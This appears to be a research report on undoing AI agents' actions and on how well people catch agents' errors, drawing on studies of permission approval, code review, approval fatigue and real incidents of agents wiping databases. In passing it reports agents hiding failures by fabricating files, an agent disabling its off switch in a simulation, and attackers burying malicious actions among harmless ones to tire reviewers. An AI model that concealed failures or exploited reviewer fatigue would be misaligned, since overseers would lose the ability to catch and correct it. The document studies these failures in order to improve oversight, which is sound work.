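How much the gap matters depends on the kind of harm. Damage from ordinary accidents, such as deleted files, grows roughly in line with the number of unchecked agents, so a rule that worked well and covered 90% of agents would prevent most of it. But if Yudkowsky is right that a single company's AI could kill everyone, a rule that binds nine companies out of ten may leave most of the danger in place. It could even increase the danger if it slowed the nine careful companies enough for the careless one to build such an AI first.

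To address that danger, the rule would have to cover every company able to build such an AI. There are far fewer of these than firms that use agents, so it should be easier to bring them all into one agreement. But each would have much more to gain by secretly breaking it.

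## Which actions can be undone

Even if every company kept both limits, an undo option would help only with actions that someone can undo, which depends partly on who tries and how soon. If the architecture firm's agent deletes a drawing, the firm's IT contractor may be able to restore it from last night's backup, but the employee supervising the agent may not have access to that backup. If the firm keeps each backup for only a month, the contractor can't restore the drawing after that either.

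Whether an action can be undone depends mostly on Waghmare and Sufi's three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to restore it, and no outsider having seen or acted on the change. An audit log often meets only the first requirement. For example, it may show exactly who could open a client's folder last week, but an agent can't restore those permissions if it isn't allowed to change them.

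### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes by what it would take to recover from them, and suggest how freely an agent should act in each. The examples below are from the architecture firm.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing has changed | Reading a list of files | Act freely |
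| R1, restorable | Meeting all three requirements | Moving a drawing to the holding folder | Act, then tell someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, that leads to an acceptable result | Booking a courier that the firm can cancel for a small fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or an unknown amount of effort | Changing who can open a client's folder | Ask every time |
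| R4, irreversible | No recovery or adequate compensation exists | Emailing a contract to the wrong client | Never act without explicit permission |

The difference between R1 and R2 can be tiny. When Waghmare and Sufi created a certain kind of table in a small database and then deleted it, the database still had a new, empty internal table. Hardly anyone would mind, but the database had not returned exactly to its earlier state, so Waghmare and Sufi class creating a table as compensable.

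Researchers also disagree about how to classify some common actions. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four similar classes and counts a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi count any deliberate message to an outsider as irreversible. A correction is probably enough if the agent gave a client the wrong meeting time, but not if it attached another client's contract. The right class can therefore depend on what a message contains, which a rule based on the tool's name can't take into account.

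### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi labeled 536 tools that agents can call, with help from AI. They put 62.1% in R0, which is for tools that change nothing. Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 (21.5% of all the tools) were in R4 and only 31 were in R1.

These labels are drafts. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Sufi kept the draft label for 75 tools (50.7%), moved 67 to a less reversible class, and moved six to a more reversible one. The largest disagreement was over R1, the class that matters most for an undo button, where Sufi kept only one of the 31 tools and moved the other 30 to less reversible classes.

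The 50.7% shows how much judgments about reversibility depend on assumptions. For example, an agent that moves a meeting in a shared calendar may trigger an automatic notice to the guests. The registry's classification leaves out side effects like this and depends only on whether the agent can move the meeting back. A stricter reviewer would count the notice too, because outsiders have now seen the change. The 50.7% doesn't measure accuracy, because Sufi had helped write the paper and the sample gave extra weight to rare classes.

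Waghmare and Sufi also tested how the labels might work as a safeguard. In 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from two sets of standard tests, some with planted attacks, they counted where different rules would have paused the agent for approval. One rule paused it before every action that changed something. A second rule used the five classes and became stricter once the agent had read any data, pausing it from then on before any call that could send data to an unapproved destination.

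In 29 runs, the researchers could link a successful attack to a particular action. The class-based rule would have paused all 29 of these actions, while the simpler rule would have paused 18. The class-based rule would have paused the other 11 because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the class-based rule would have paused the agent 1,904 times, or before about 22% of its calls, compared with 1,895 times for the simpler rule. In these tests, sorting actions by reversibility would have given a person the chance to stop more attacks, but it would not have reduced the number of approvals. The replay also can't show whether a person would have refused the harmful actions.

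### Many irreversible tools, few irreversible calls

The registry counts each tool once, however often agents use it, so the 21.5% figure is compatible with Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible. Suppose a coding agent has five tools, and only the one that sends email is irreversible. If the agent makes 199 calls to the other four and sends one email, 20% of its tools are irreversible but only 0.5% of its calls are.

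Anthropic's sample widens this gap because it leans towards software engineering, where an agent may edit the same files dozens of times and each edit counts separately. The registry also labels a tool by its most serious effect unless a rule identifies a safer use, so a database tool can be in R4 even if agents use it mostly for harmless queries.

Even if only a small share of calls are irreversible, a large share of jobs can include one. If every call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. The real figure is probably lower, because irreversible calls are likely to cluster in certain jobs, such as answering customers. If an agent could reliably recognise these calls, people could focus their checks on them.

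### How engineers build an undo

The simplest way to undo an action is to restore a snapshot, a saved copy of the earlier state. Engineers can also group steps into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. When neither method can bring back the earlier state, they can use a compensating action, such as a refund or a correction, to make up for the change.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, used snapshots and transactions in a system of agents that repairs faults in cloud computing services without human help. For each attempted repair, the system:

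1. records the current state;
2. runs up to 20 commands and keeps a list of what they changed;
3. scores how badly the service is doing, using the number of alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines;
4. keeps the repair if the score is no worse than before, and otherwise reverses the commands, starting with the last.

In one example, a bad repair raises the severity score from 15 to 30, and undoing it brings the score back to 15. The system is also meant to refuse any command it can't reverse, or replace it with a reversible one. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume, much like the architecture firm's holding folder, instead of deleting it.

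Undo made the system more useful as well as safer. On 13 repair problems, the full system solved nine. It solved only three when it could try again without undoing its last attempt, and two when it had a single attempt. The full system took about 13.5 minutes per problem, compared with just over a minute for a single attempt. The test was small, but it suggests that the improved performance makes up for some of the effort of building an undo.

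The protection depends on what the severity score measures. If a repair corrupted customers' records without setting off an alert, the score wouldn't rise and the system would keep the change. Undoing a change also can't reverse the disruption customers experienced while the service was at its worst. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult when a system interacts with the outside world, and their method allows only one agent to make changes at a time.

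Zhai and colleagues distinguish the agent's own state from the state of the world. The agent's state is a record of what it has read and concluded, and software can restore this record to any earlier point. Restoring the record may not undo what the agent has done in the world. If the restored record doesn't show that the agent sent an email, the agent might even send it again.

They used this distinction to handle users who change their minds mid-task. For example, an agent might be organising an indoor dinner when the user asks for an outdoor barbecue instead. The method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, returns the agent to the point just before it, compensates for what it can, and replans the rest. In tests with simulated tools, the results scored 3.07 out of 5, compared with 3.17 for starting over, a difference that could be due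 to chance. The method discarded an average of 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for starting over.

A better planner couldn't have removed the remaining costs, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Zhai and colleagues conclude that people should either change the tools, for example by adding ways to cancel an action, or arrange the work so that irreversible steps come last. This order also gives a reviewer more time before anything permanent happens.

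Even an agent's own state may be hard to restore. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that carry memories and permissions from one job to the next. A mistaken note can shape a later summary, which can then guide decisions for months, so deleting the note doesn't remove its influence. In the 435 works the survey covers, researchers paid much more attention to storing and retrieving such information than to recovering from errors in it.

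### Looking for a way back before acting

An agent can also check whether an action can be undone before taking it. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches for a sequence of steps to reverse each proposed change. People first have to list which tools can undo which others, how confident they are in each undo, and how much it would lose. An undo with 90% confidence and a 10% loss would score 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the system blocks the change if that score is below 0.80.

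Kang and colleagues tested the system on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, using six AI models. Average scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. The airline results were the best, with gains for four of the six models. In the shop simulation, one model's average score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The system often blocked returns and exchanges there, and these may have been what the customers wanted.

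The airline gains are also weak evidence that searching for ways to undo actions helps. A version that recognised almost no ways to undo anything, and so refused nearly every change, improved one model's score about as much as the full system did. The scores also measured whether the agent completed its tasks correctly, not how much harm the system prevented. So failing to find a way to undo an action is at best a reason to ask someone, since many useful actions, including some that customers request, are hard to reverse.

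### When an undo destroys later work

Even when an undo works, it can erase work that people have done since the agent acted. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a colleague's later edit, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's change. This removed both edits in every version of the test.

Databases had the same problem. After an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it, undoing the agent's action by deleting the table also deleted the row. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a test that only compared it with the original would have passed. In Git, which many programmers use to track versions of their code, a command meant to undo the agent's change instead removed a colleague's later change from the current version and left the agent's in place.

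More careful methods avoided these losses. When the two edits were in different paragraphs, software could compare the versions and remove only the agent's edit. When both edits changed the same line, the software left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. Waghmare and Sufi chose a few cases that were likely to cause trouble, so these tests don't show how often undo fails in practice.

An action can become harder to undo over time even if the backup lasts forever. An hour after an architecture firm's agent reorganises a project folder, an employee can restore the old version. Three weeks later, colleagues may have added dozens of drawings and linked them to the new locations, and someone would have to separate their work from the agent's changes by hand.

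### What people recovered after real accidents

Several accidents in 2026 show how much recovery depends on copies the agent can't reach. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) describes an agent in the coding tool Cursor that wiped a company's database in nine seconds. That is too little time to start a backup, so a usable copy has to exist already.

A backup may not be enough to undo a deletion. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. A backup contains only what existed when it was made, so restoring from a nightly backup can lose up to a day's work. Another agent reportedly wiped a television season that represented months of editing, and Tom's Hardware reported that the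 show could not air.

William Baude's lecture notes and Nick Davidov's family photos survived because another company's servers held copies that the agent had not destroyed. Nobody could recover the file history of the stock-options project.

These cases probably make recovery look harder than it usually is, because few people would report an accident they fixed from a backup in five minutes. But they all involved files or databases, which are among the easiest things to copy. An agent that handles payments or messages can do harm that no backup could repair.

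### Measuring which options an action removes

Researchers were trying to define reversibility mathematically before agents like these existed. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted to discourage an AI from doing needless damage, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room, without having to list every kind of damage in advance. Their measure is based on how many possible states of the world an action puts out of reach:

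*d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)*

Here *s* is the state after the agent acts, *s′* is the state there would have been if it had done nothing, and *N* is the number of possible states. The sum covers every possible state *x*. In the simplest version, *R(s; x)* is 1 if the agent can get from *s* to *x*, and 0 if it can't. So *d* is the share of all states that the agent could have reached from *s′* but can't reach from *s*. The agent's reward falls by *βd*, where *β* sets how much losing options counts relative to doing the task.

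Suppose the architecture firm's drive holds only a signed contract and an old draft, and deletion is permanent. The drive has four possible states: it holds both files, only the contract, only the draft, or neither. If the agent does nothing, it can still reach all four.

| The agent's action | States it can still reach | Penalty before multiplying by *β* |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves both files | 4 of 4 | 0 |
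| Deletes the draft | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| Deletes the contract | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| Deletes both files | 1 of 4 | 0.75 |

Moving a file to a holding folder would carry no penalty if the agent could move it back. The penalty also rises with the damage. Under an older measure, the penalty depended only on whether the agent could return to its starting point, so deleting either file incurred the maximum penalty, and the agent then had no reason to avoid deleting the other.

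A penalty for irreversible changes should compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, because some of those changes would happen anyway. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry diner. When the penalty compared the world with its starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because the diner eating it would have been an irreversible change. Comparing the world with the outcome of inaction fixed this, since the diner would have eaten the sushi without the agent's involvement.

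Comparing an agent's actions with doing nothing from the start caused a different problem when the agent's job was to rescue a vase from the end of a belt. Some versions of the agent saved the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because it would have broken without them. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compared each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the agent has saved the vase, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent is penalized for putting it back. They also predicted the later effects of each action, so that the agent couldn't escape the penalty for damage that came a few steps later.

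The measure doesn't necessarily protect an off switch. In another test, the agent could disable a switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. An agent using the formula above disabled the switch when the researchers compared its actions with doing nothing from the start. The formula penalises only lost options, and disabling the switch gave the agent more options. A version that penalised gains as well as losses prevented this, but Krakovna and colleagues warned that it could also discourage useful changes.

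All of these tests used tiny simulated worlds. The exact calculation compares every possible state with every other, which is impossible for anything as complicated as an office. Engineers would have to choose a smaller set of states to represent the rest.

### Which changes matter to people

The table gives the same penalty for deleting the signed contract as for deleting the draft, although the firm would care far more about the contract. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving each state a weight, which an AI could learn from people's judgments. Suppose the weights are 0.2 for keeping both files, 0.6 for keeping only the contract, and 0.1 for each of the other two states, instead of a quarter for each. The penalty is then 0.3 for deleting the draft and 0.8 for deleting the contract. But these weights come from someone who already knows that the contract is more important.

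Any measure of reversibility has to ignore some changes, because every action changes something permanently. Even reading a file uses electricity and may add a line to a log. When Waghmare and Sufi tested whether an undo had restored a Git project exactly, they ignored some internal logs and timestamps. This is sensible, but a fraud investigator might need those timestamps.

People also want some irreversible changes. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that an agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so *β* has to be low enough to allow this but high enough to protect the vase.

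This brings back part of the translation problem. Shah expected that specifying what "undo" covers would be the easier part. He seems to be right about files, because a company can save nearly everything and decide later what matters. But it can't store a copy of its clients' trust or a patient's health. In such cases, a list of the changes an AI must be able to undo starts to look much like a list of what people value.

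### Harm that no backup can repair

Disclosing information is the clearest example of an action that can't be undone. If an architecture firm's AI agent sends a client's plans to a competitor, deleting the message won't make the competitor forget them. Changing a leaked password can make it useless, but there is no similar remedy for a leaked medical diagnosis or business secret.

Persuasion can be hard to undo because it changes what someone believes and may do next. Suppose a firm's agent convinces a client that a building needs no further safety survey. The firm can correct the claim the next day, but by then the client may have cancelled the surveyor or passed the advice on to someone the firm doesn't know about. Some of the effect may remain even if the client accepts the correction, since people don't always remember which of their views rested on the original claim.

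Physical injury also fails the requirement for exact restoration. A court can award an injured person money, but this doesn't restore their health, and they never agreed to the exchange. Coding agents seldom create this risk directly, but Anthropic's sample included a group of tool calls about moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around laboratories, though some may have been simulated. For work like this, people have to prevent the harm by checking the action beforehand or keeping the agent away from it.

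Gradual change is harder to notice, because every step may be reversible when the agent takes it. Suppose the firm's agent moves three old drawings a day to the holding folder, which deletes anything that has been there for ninety days. An employee could restore any drawing on the day the agent moves it. After a year of working days, the agent has moved about 750 drawings, and most of them have been permanently deleted. Anthropic's 0.8% figure wouldn't reflect this loss, because it counts each call separately.

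A firm can also lose the ability to manage without its agent. In the first month, it could switch the agent off and go back to its old way of working. After five years, the people who knew the old way may have left, and the new staff may never have learned it. No single decision was irreversible, so a reviewer who judged each action separately would have had no reason to reject any of them. To notice the change in time, someone would have to compare the firm every few months with how it worked before it adopted the agent.

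## How well people catch an AI's mistakes

When nobody can undo an agent's action, checking it beforehand is the only protection. Several experiments in 2026 measured how well people check agents' work. In three of them, people let through about 40% to 60% of the errors, often without sensing that anything was wrong.

### Approving an agent's actions

In Yan's experiment, 113 US adults from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and banking. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were required by the user's instructions and seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Yan compared three ways of giving permission.

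| Who decides | People | Overreach blocked | Approval requests per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves or refuses every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18 |
| An AI model allows some actions and passes the rest to the person | 44 | 53.9% | 10 |
| The person sets standing rules beforehand | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The people who decided on every action approved 40% of the overreaching actions, even though each request described the action in plain language. The figure falls to 32% without a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people approved and many travellers would welcome. About a third let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet, and about a third let it read their private messages.

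Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since people could have liked an idea when they saw it. But in the group with standing rules, participants approved 24 of the 56 requests for overreaching actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

Automated review also failed at the step where a person decides. The AI model passed all seven overreach actions to a person, but people approved 46% of them. They weren't noticeably stricter, even though they had only ten requests to consider instead of 18.

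Standing rules did worst, mainly because they decided so few cases in advance. Participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the overreach. Yan couldn't establish why this rate was so much higher than in the other groups. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

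The gap between standing rules and approving every action was statistically significant, but the gap between standing rules and automated review was not after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Nineteen of the 35 people with standing rules joined after random assignment had ended, though the results were similar without them.

People who decided on every action spent an average of about eight seconds on each. The assistant was slow in Wentworth's sense, but these people used little of the time they had. They also had no real money or messages to lose.

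If people stop 60% of overreach, an undo option would have to reverse seven eighths of the rest for the two limits together to stop 95%. Most of Yan's examples couldn't be reversed. The user might get refunds for the lounge pass and some travel insurance, but couldn't recover the permanently deleted timesheet or stop people from having already read the assistant's public post.

### Checking finished work

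Lee argued that finished work is easier to judge than a string of separate commands. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied something close to this. Each of 36 people used a coding agent to write the code for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect in two, and failed visibly in two.

Code with a silent defect passed the tests supplied with the task, as correct code did. The researchers had warned participants that these tests covered only basic functions. Code with a visible defect failed the tests, and a comment explained the problem. Participants readily noticed these failures and couldn't move on until the tests passed.

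They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with results, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

Participants missed 43 defects, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. A firm therefore can't learn much by asking its reviewers whether they are sure.

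Asking people how thoroughly they checked may be more useful. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher on the task where they fixed the defect. Participants' eye movements and heart rates were not reliable signs of whether they would fix a defect.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This doesn't show that taking longer helped, because people who found a defect then had to spend time repairing it.

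A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the very next task, but one of 11 when a correct piece of work came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, it is a problem for Shah's path of growing trust, because each success would make people less likely to catch the next error.

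### Showing people what the agent did

Reviewers might catch more errors if they could see the agent's steps more clearly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, people used the agent's ordinary display, a long list of steps with screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Three of those six users noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer. Participants found the list repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else.

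The researchers then tried three kinds of summary. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The researchers tested each summary on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. That is a poor test of an answer, because an agent can go to the right website and still copy the wrong price.

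In the final study, the researchers compared the ordinary display with one that linked the checklist to the full list of steps. People took an average of 230 seconds to reject a wrong answer with the linked display, down from 271 with the ordinary one. Their overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.9% to 77.1%. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the gain came from rejecting two fewer correct ones.

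Their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The checklist may have contributed to this by putting a green tick beside each requirement the agent appeared to have met. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had done something, the checklist repeated the mistake.

### Why more requests can mean less safety

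None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens after hundreds of requests. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled approval fatigue with a formula for the chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action:

*r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))*

Here *ℓ* is the request's place in the queue and *C* is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. The chance of catching one then falls to 60% by the 45th request and 20% by the 65th, and stays at 20% after that.

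Suppose an agent at the architecture firm proposes 100 actions, ten of them dangerous. Software sends the actions that look riskiest to an employee, and the dangerous ones are spread evenly through her queue. The firm chooses how many actions she sees. The formula gives these results for this invented example.

| Requests the employee sees | Dangerous actions among them | Dangerous actions she catches | Dangerous actions that go ahead |
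|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 9 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.6 | 4.4 |

Showing her everything is the worst choice here, because the harmless requests use up attention that she needs for the dangerous ones. But the benefit of showing her less depends on how well the software chooses what she sees. If it picked 50 actions at random, only about five would be dangerous, and she would catch about 4.4 of those. The other 5.6 dangerous actions would go ahead, which is more than if she saw all 100.

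Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions that an AI had scored for risk. Safety peaked when the software sent 64% to 72% of the actions to the reviewer, depending on the reviewer's capacity. When that capacity was 25, 42% of the dangerous actions went ahead at the best setting, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw everything. These percentages are not sensible targets for a real agent, because Turan deliberately chose hard cases and labelled two thirds of them dangerous.

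The AI model's risk scores were real measurements, but the reviewer's fatigue was simulated without human participants. Turan chose the shape of the curve instead of fitting it to data. Turan also asked an AI model to label the actions while playing three different kinds of reviewer. The cautious one called 45 of the 125 actions safe, while the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Real reviewers may disagree less or more than this, but a firm would still have to decide whose idea of "dangerous" its software should follow.

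In the model, an attacker could also exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. If the software sends 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the attack succeeds 40% of the time. If it sends only 26%, the reviewer is still fresh and catches the attack. The attacker would need about 100 harmless actions to begin tiring the reviewer.

Accident reports provide some evidence that reviewing an agent's actions is a burden. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often review works.

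### Inattention, missing evidence and lack of understanding

People miss errors for at least three reasons, and extra time doesn't help equally with all of them.

- **Inattention.** The reviewer has the information in front of her but doesn't take it in.
- **Missing evidence.** She reads everything carefully, but nothing she has reveals the error.
- **Lack of understanding.** She sees the evidence but doesn't realise what it means.

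Thirty-one of the file accidents happened partly because the approval request showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run a script called "setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises everything inside the script. Davidov faced a similar problem with the photo folder that Claude Cowork wrongly treated as empty, because the request didn't show what was in the folder.

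Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 43 cases where they failed to fix a silent defect.

| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory tests | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Looked for a particular fault, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
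| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 cases, the participant never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. In one task, for example, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this. A participant who thought to test refunds could have found it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero.

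The causes are therefore hard to separate in practice. Someone may run a general check because they are tired, because the passing tests have reassured them, or because they don't know what else could go wrong. The only clear cases of lack of understanding are the five people who had evidence of the defect and didn't recognise it.

More time helps a reviewer who is inattentive because she is rushed. It helps much less if she has already read 200 requests and needs a break or a shorter queue. When evidence is missing, more time helps only if she suspects a problem and can investigate, for example by opening the folder or running her own test. Dissanayake and colleagues let participants decide when they were satisfied with their code, and most of those who missed a defect had stopped because they thought the code was fine.

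Extra time helps least when people miss a mistake because they don't understand the work. An extra hour won't teach an office manager to spot a structural flaw in a drawing, so the firm would have to give the drawing to an engineer. If nobody has the necessary knowledge, slowing the AI down won't enable people to judge its work.

### Rare errors, high stakes and deception

Real reviewers will often have a harder job than the people in these experiments, because the experiments included so many errors. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's experiment were overreach, and half the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study were wrong, whereas a useful agent might make a serious error once in a thousand actions.

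People tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in pictures of white blood cells. The students missed 51% of the cancerous cells when 10% of the pictures showed them, and a smaller share as they became more common.

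Adding reviewers didn't solve this problem. At 10%, a majority vote of seven people missed more cancerous cells than a typical individual did, because a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters make. A firm could instead hold an agent's action whenever any reviewer objects, which would catch more errors but also stop more harmless actions.

Higher stakes might make people more careful. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked more in serious work. An architect who could lose her licence over a bad drawing has a much stronger reason to look closely than someone earning $10 for a simulation. Few participants in these experiments were experts, and none had much to lose, so the results can't show how well a motivated professional would catch an AI's mistakes.

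These studies also can't show how well people would catch an AI that was trying to deceive them. Yan's requests described the overreach honestly. Dissanayake and colleagues designed their silent defects to pass the supplied tests, but the agent didn't tailor its errors to the person checking them. If an AI could predict what its reviewers would miss, the catch rate would be closer to the 8% for the hardest task than to the average of 39%.

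Milder forms of concealment already occur. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures from users, for instance by fabricating files or substituting another source for one they couldn't reach. A reviewer who relies on such an agent's summary may have no reason to look further.

### Remedies

Mitchell and colleagues propose many ways to improve human review. For example, reviewers could write down their own view before seeing the agent's, judge related changes together, take required breaks, or rotate between tasks. Most of the evidence for these measures comes from other fields, so it isn't clear how much they would help people who supervise agents.

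One proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether reviewers catch them, as airports have done with baggage screeners. If the architecture firm planted 30 errors and its employee caught 18, it would estimate her catch rate at 60%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 77%. The estimate would apply only to errors like the planted ones. The firm would also need software to block any planted error she approved. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff.

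Epping and colleagues tested something similar with 290 people on a commercial platform for labelling medical images. About a third of the images had known answers, and people received feedback on those. Of the other images, 20% showed cancerous cells. When the researchers raised the share of known images showing cancerous cells from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms. Planted errors might therefore keep a reviewer alert as well as measure her performance, but they might also lead her to make more needless objections.

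Another change was to ask people for the probability that a cell was cancerous instead of a yes or no. When 20% of the known images were cancerous, the combined yes-or-no answers of nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells. When the researchers averaged nine people's probabilities and used the known images to correct for their bias, the miss rate fell to about 9%, with a false alarm rate of around 3%. An employee could rate the chance that a deletion is a mistake, and the firm could hold any deletion rated above a low threshold. Nobody has yet shown that this works as well for an agent's actions as for pictures of cells.

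Feedback may help too. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three pieces of code had performed before giving them three more. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. More of them recognised the defect when they checked, though they didn't check more often. Every participant received the feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

Sending people fewer but more important requests has had mixed results. It improves safety in Turan's simulation, but when Yan's automated review cut the number of requests by almost half, people still approved nearly half the overreach. Yan's experiment took only about 11 minutes, so fatigue may have had little time to build up. The requests also used the same wording as in the other groups, so people weren't told why the model had singled out an action. Requests that gave the reason might work better.

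For actions that a user never wants, a firm rule is more dependable than another request. The few "never" rules in Yan's experiment blocked 31 overreach actions without anyone needing to pay attention at the time, but they also blocked 11 actions that the day's tasks required. For private information, "never" would have blocked all the overreach and none of the required actions, but only ten of the 35 people chose it.

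## What double-checking costs, compared with fuller alignment

Review takes time even when it works badly, and better review usually takes more. A simple model shows how much of an AI's advantage that time uses up. Suppose a job takes a person *H* minutes, reviewing the AI's version takes *R* minutes, and the AI's version is acceptable with probability *p*. If she redoes every version she rejects, the average job takes her:

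*R + (1 − p)H*

At the architecture firm, an employee might need an hour to write a door schedule, which lists every door in a building. Checking the agent's version takes her ten minutes. The agent gets 80% of schedules right, and she rewrites the rest from scratch. The average schedule then takes 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 22 minutes, so she works about 2.7 times as fast as without the agent.

| Share the agent gets right | Average time per schedule | Speed compared with no AI | Share of her time spent on review |
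|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 minutes | 1.5 times | 25% |
| 80% | 22 minutes | 2.7 times | 45% |
| 95% | 13 minutes | 4.6 times | 77% |
| 100% | 10 minutes | 6 times | 100% |

Even a perfect agent can make her at most *H/R* times as fast (six times here), because she still spends ten minutes on every schedule. An agent that got fewer than one in six schedules right would slow her down.

Checking also takes up a larger share of the time as the agent improves. When the agent gets 80% right, perfecting it would save 12 minutes per schedule, while halving the review time would save five. At 95%, perfecting the agent would save only three minutes, while halving the review time would still save five.

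The model assumes that she catches every error. In Yan's experiment, people let through 40% of overreach. If she misses the same share of bad schedules, her average time falls to about 17 minutes because she redoes fewer of them, but 8% of all schedules go out wrong. That average leaves out the consequences of those errors, such as someone ordering the wrong doors. The model also doesn't fit jobs like emergency braking, where the AI is no use if it has to wait for a person.

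### What experts' time shows

OpenAI researchers used almost the same formula in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tested AI models on 220 tasks based on real professional work in 44 occupations. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, so review limits the speedup to about 3.7 times, however good the model is.

GPT-5 was far from the cap. Graders preferred its work to a human expert's 39% of the time. If an expert let GPT-5 try once and redid whatever fell short, she would work 1.12 times as fast and cut costs by a factor of 1.18. If she kept asking for new versions until one was good enough, she would work 1.39 times as fast and cut costs by a factor of 1.63. Graders preferred the work of an older model, GPT-4o, only 12.5% of the time, and using it would have made her slower.

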